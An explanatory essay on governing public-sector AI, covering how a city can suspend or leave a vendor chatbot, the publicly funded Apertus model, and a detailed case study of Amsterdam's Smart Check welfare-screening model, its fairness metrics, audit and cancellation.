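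Finally, somebody outside the benefits office needs the power to suspend the system, and should have to use it when errors pass a limit that the council set in advance. The limit should cover both missed overpayments and false accusations. A city that would switch off its fraud model for missing too many overpayments, but only "review" it for accusing too many honest people, is treating missed overpayments as the more serious error without saying so. Suspension also requires a fallback, which the office may not have if it has dismissed the caseworkers who used to do the job by hand, so the city should rehearse a week without the model every year.

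### Leaving

If the operator ignores the audits and loses the appeals, the remaining protection is to stop using the system. Claimants can't, because they have nowhere else to claim, so the city has to drop the vendor on their behalf. Until then, it should keep a telephone line and a counter where people can get the same service without the chatbot.

To leave a vendor, the city needs its material in a form that another supplier can use. That material includes the instructions, settings, logs, test questions and corrections that caseworkers have made over the years. The corrections are often the most valuable part, and a vendor may claim to own them unless the contract says otherwise. Privacy International reports that British officials describe their work with AI companies as "collaborations" and not "procurement". Such agreements may lack the exit terms that a buyer would normally negotiate.

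A second supplier would make the city's threat to leave the first believable. The city could send a tenth of its questions to another chatbot and compare the answers, which would also give it an ongoing test for slant. It would have to pay for two integrations and two security reviews, and each vendor would probably offer it a worse price. The comparison is much less useful if both products run on the same developer's model.

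Another possibility is a model built with public money. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They published the model, the training code and the methods for rebuilding the training data. Researchers can therefore check the choice of training texts for slant, which commercial developers seldom allow. A city can also run Apertus on its own machines, where nobody else can change or withdraw it.

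This independence is expensive. The Swiss programme behind Apertus started with about 20 million francs and 10 million hours of processor time, and a city that only wants to run the model still needs hardware and engineers. The first version of Apertus performed roughly like Meta's open models of 2024, which puts it far behind the best commercial ones. That may be good enough for explaining appeal deadlines from a set of approved documents, but in a long conversation in Somali about a complicated tenancy, a weaker model may give the claimant worse advice. The city can find out by running its acceptance test on Apertus and a commercial model.

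Public ownership also doesn't settle whose values the model follows. The Swiss team wrote and published its own charter, drawing on Swiss political traditions, to guide answers on contested questions. Swiss voters did not adopt the charter, and a benefits office in another country would be importing it. A government that funds a national model can put pressure on its developers, and could ask for changes that no commercial customer could demand. Whichever model it uses, the benefits office still writes the system prompt. Several cities could share the upkeep of an open model and let each member keep an older version if it objected to a change, so that no single government could alter the answers for everyone.

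## A complete case: Amsterdam's welfare screening model

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam built and tried out Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications should be investigated. The city took most of the precautions that experts recommend. It disclosed the model's design, tested the model for bias, compared it with the city's own caseworkers, consulted welfare clients, ran a limited trial, and stopped when the results were bad, 20 months after the welfare clients had told the city to stop.

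### What the city built

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city official's figures in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported together and the Pulitzer Center republished. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and reject a larger share of those it investigated. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than its caseworkers. One document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 residents spared from debt collection.

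The model used 15 features, which are facts about an applicant such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see how much an applicant's assets, for example, raised the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 were flagged for further investigation, but not automatically refused. The Municipality of Amsterdam states in its register that one enforcement officer checked whether the flag made sense, another investigated, and an official from a different department decided.

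The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' audit methodology, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the welfare population. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement.

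Because the proportions differ so much, a score of 0.56 indicates a much lower probability that an investigation is deserved for an ordinary applicant than for a training case. Suppose that half of the training cases and 7 per cent of ordinary applications deserved investigation, and that the two sets differed in no other way. The odds that an application deserves investigation would then be 1 to 1 in training but 7 to 93 in ordinary use, about 13 times lower. A score of 0.56 would correspond to a probability of only about 9 per cent, so for applications at that score the city would accept about ten needless investigations for each justified one. The real figure may be quite different, because people whom caseworkers already suspected differ from other applicants in many ways. Stating the trade-off as a ratio would still help a council debate it, because 0.56 looks like a technical setting.

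### One model, opposite verdicts

Lighthouse obtained the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. "Blameless" here means that the application did not warrant further investigation.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | How much of the group does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | How much of the whole group does it wrongly flag? | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
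| False discovery rate | How many of the people it flags are blameless? | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| False positive rate | How many of the blameless people does it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

An official who considered only the share of flags that were wrong would conclude that the model was biased against Dutch applicants, because that share was higher for them. The other three measures show bias in the opposite direction, but by different amounts.

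The false positive share follows from two of the others:

false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate

For non-Dutch applicants this gives 0.5304 × 0.3333 = 17.68 per cent. For Dutch applicants it gives 0.3458 × 0.3960 = 13.69 per cent, which differs from the published figure only by rounding. Non-Dutch applicants had a lower false discovery rate, but the model flagged a much larger share of them, so a larger share faced a needless investigation.

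The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so every group should carry an equal part of that burden. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) adds that the false positive share is easier to calculate, since it requires only the number of wrongful flags and the size of the group. Calculating the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the people the model did not flag were blameless, and the only way to find out is to investigate people nobody suspects.

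However, the city's measure, the false positive share, can understate the harm to a group with fewer blameless members, because the model has fewer people to flag wrongly. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of each group that was blameless, which was about 40 per cent of the non-Dutch group and 53 per cent of the Dutch group. (These proportions are so low that the figures probably describe cases like those in the training data, not ordinary applicants.) The false positive share was 29 per cent higher for non-Dutch applicants, but a blameless non-Dutch applicant was 70 per cent more likely to be flagged than a blameless Dutch one. Among ordinary applicants, the two measures would show nearly the same disparity if most applicants are blameless.

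The handbook also contains a decision tree for choosing a measure. One of its early questions is whether officials trust the labels. If they don't, the tree directs them to a method that tests how a decision would change if a person's characteristics were different, rather than to any measure based on errors. Amsterdam had admitted that its labels were subjective, so its own handbook arguably pointed to a different kind of test. The handbook also advises officials to ask a sample of the people affected what fairness means to them. The city's published account of its meetings with welfare clients mentions a discussion of the bias analysis, but not of which measure to use.

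### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The best-known dispute over such measures concerned COMPAS, the score that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The vendor replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be correct, because four quantities are tied together in any group:

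false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the proportion of the group that has the property the model is meant to detect. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the proportion of flagged people who have the property, or one minus the false discovery rate. FNR, the false negative rate, is the proportion of people with the property whom the model does not flag. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their false positive rates and false negative rates cannot both be equal unless the model never flags anyone without the property. In the Florida data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so some imbalance was unavoidable.

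Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They set three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.3, 30 per cent have the property.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people who have the property receive the same average score in both groups.
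- *Balance for the negative class*: people who lack it receive the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. A score can nearly meet all three only if one of those two cases nearly holds. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to caseworkers who estimate risk as much as to software.

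Lighthouse overstates the theorems when it writes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. The theorems show that certain measures can't all be equal across groups at the same time, not that every improvement in one makes another worse. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B warrant investigation. The model correctly flags 48 people in group A and 32 in group B, and wrongly flags 20 in group A and 6 in group B. The city then corrects some faulty records, and the model stops flagging 12 of the 20 people it had wrongly flagged in group A.

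| Measure | Group A before | Group A after | Group B throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 68% | 56% | 38% |
| False positive share | 20% | 8% | 6% |
| False discovery rate | 29% | 14% | 16% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 20% | 10% |

The gap between the groups shrinks on all four measures, although their base rates still differ.

The theorems don't force a choice between the city's measure and the false discovery rate either. A model that flagged 20 per cent of each group, and was wrong about 30 per cent of the people it flagged in each, would have a false positive share of 6 per cent in both groups. With base rates of 60 and 47 per cent, roughly those in Lighthouse's figures, only the error rates would have to differ, with the model flagging 15 per cent of blameless people in one group and 11 per cent in the other.

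There are other partial ways around the limit. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires the scores to be calibrated and the yes-or-no decisions to have equal error rates, so no single output has to meet both conditions. An official can also set a separate threshold for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, in which a threshold of 0.30 for the second group raises its false positive rate to 26.9 per cent, the same as the first group's. This wrongly flags more people in the second group and makes nobody in the first better off. Chouldechova warns that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and a council that saw this example might well prefer the unequal rates.

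### The correction and the pilot

In May 2022 the team ran the first model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators rechecked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14 per cent more often than women. The team also measured its caseworkers' errors in the same way, which few agencies do. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

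The team tried to correct the model by *reweighting*, which changes how much each training case counts. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among blameless cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the training data between features common among migrants and being worth investigating. After retraining, the gap in the false positive share almost vanished, and the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

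The correction widened other gaps. Flagged Dutch applicants had already been more likely to have done nothing wrong, and that difference grew substantially. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children also grew. The city learned of this only from outsiders because it had not checked for bias against parents.

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and barely changed the chance of finding a real problem. The model's bias had also reversed. It now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, much as the caseworkers had done.

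Some of this reversal may have been chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 10 per cent of 800 men and 12.2 per cent of 800 women, the rate for women would be 22 per cent higher, but an unbiased model would produce a gap that large about one time in six. The gap between nationalities seems to have been larger, and Lighthouse calls it substantial. The low threshold probably explains the extra investigations, as Lighthouse suggests, and raising it would have been easy, but nobody has explained why the bias changed direction.

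Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research website, gives a more favorable account of the model. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse objects that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first check during the pilot, so the city had no parallel results to compare. The joint news story, however, describes a person reviewing the same applications. If Lighthouse is right, the pilot is weak evidence that the model was either better or worse than the people it replaced. It is stronger evidence that reweighting did not produce a reliable balance between groups, because that depends only on the model's own results.

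In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure it would prevent unintended discrimination. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted to keep testing for about another 12 months. The city council agreed with the alderman's decision the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

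### An audit without the files

Outsiders can check much of this because the city promptly sent Lighthouse the model and its documentation. Lighthouse had requested code, documents and data in January 2023, expecting the long fight it had faced elsewhere. Reporters could then use the model to score invented applicants. European data-protection law prevented the city from handing over the records of real applicants, and nobody could measure how often the model was wrong without them.

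They agreed on a workaround in which Lighthouse wrote the tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned only totals. For each group, the totals showed how many people the model had flagged correctly, flagged wrongly, cleared correctly and missed. The tests covered gender, three age limits, Dutch and Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood, at several stages of the model's development. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the arrangement as the first of its kind that Lighthouse knows of. The arrangement suits any agency that holds sensitive records. Lighthouse published the code and the totals so that others can repeat the calculations.

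This kind of audit depends on trusting the operator, because the city could have sent false numbers. Lighthouse saw no sign that it had, and the results largely matched unpublished internal reports. More seriously, the city couldn't reproduce its own split of the data into training and test cases, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain.

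Totals for one characteristic at a time also can't show how the model treated people with combinations of characteristics. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality might leave migrant women badly treated, and Lighthouse's totals can't confirm or refute that. An auditor who sees only totals also can't reopen a file to check whether an investigator was right to call an application suspicious. If investigators were harsher on one group, some of their mistakes would appear in the tables as the model's successes.

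More access is possible. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) describes an independent audit that used five years of a public employment agency's real decision data and followed people through the whole recruitment process. A city that can't allow that much access could let a body with legal access to personal data, such as an audit office, rerun a random selection of the tests and reread a sample of files.

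### What the Participation Council could stop

Amsterdam's Participation Council advised the city on work and income. It had up to 15 members, including people on benefits and representatives of interest groups. City staff first presented Smart Check to the Council in autumn 2021. "We distrusted it from the start," Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told reporters. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the Council advised the city to stop the experiment.

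Its members objected to particular variables, especially year of birth, because they thought treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. The city removed age and some other variables, but changing the model could not resolve their remaining objections. They argued that only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so processing everybody's personal data to find them was disproportionate. At that rate, the pilot's 1,600 applications would have contained about 48 fraudulent ones. They also argued that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without democratic control. The city could answer that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt, and that a caseworker already read every application.

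The Council could only advise, so it could not have stopped the project. The city used the advice that improved the model but set aside the advice to abandon it. De Koning doubts that the Council would ever have agreed, and says there was too much emotion in the group about the benefits system. That may be true, but members who remembered the childcare benefits scandal had reasons for their distrust. The city's later descriptions are selective. Open Research Amsterdam's full account reports the call to stop, but its overview of participation projects omits that call and credits the Council with "valuable input".

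The city was entitled to reject the advice, since an alderman answers to an elected city council and the Participation Council did not represent all residents. But the city council learned of the project only in March 2023, years after work began and in the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said that councillors were "being informed" and not asked to vote. The project went ahead against the advice of the people it would screen, without a vote by the body that had the authority to overrule them.

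### Whether residents wanted the screening

Smart Check failed by its own technical standards. If the pilot had instead produced fewer investigations and equal false positive shares, it would have met the alderman's condition about discrimination and the city would probably have continued, but the Council's complaint about privacy and proportionality would have been just as strong. De Zwart raised both kinds of objection in November 2023, when he advised the city to stop. He argued that the model risked automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. He also questioned using AI on such vulnerable people at all.

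An inventory of the value choices would have revealed this early if it had started with whether to build a screening model and who should decide. IJmker has said that the city's many protocols hid political questions that can't be settled with a checkbox, such as what kind of profiling is justified.

Stopping the model didn't settle those questions either. Amsterdam returned to caseworkers whose decisions, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, calls this "a bit like no decision" because many of de Zwart's criticisms also apply to the caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminates and adds that the Council had always said so.

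She and other advocates wanted the city to work on different problems, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living and the burden of documenting every change in a claimant's life. IJmker discussed with a colleague whether the money could have paid for staff to contact residents in person. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Such a model would also need personal data and make errors, but an error might mean an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit. The Participation Council can no longer advise on that choice because it ceased to exist in 2024.
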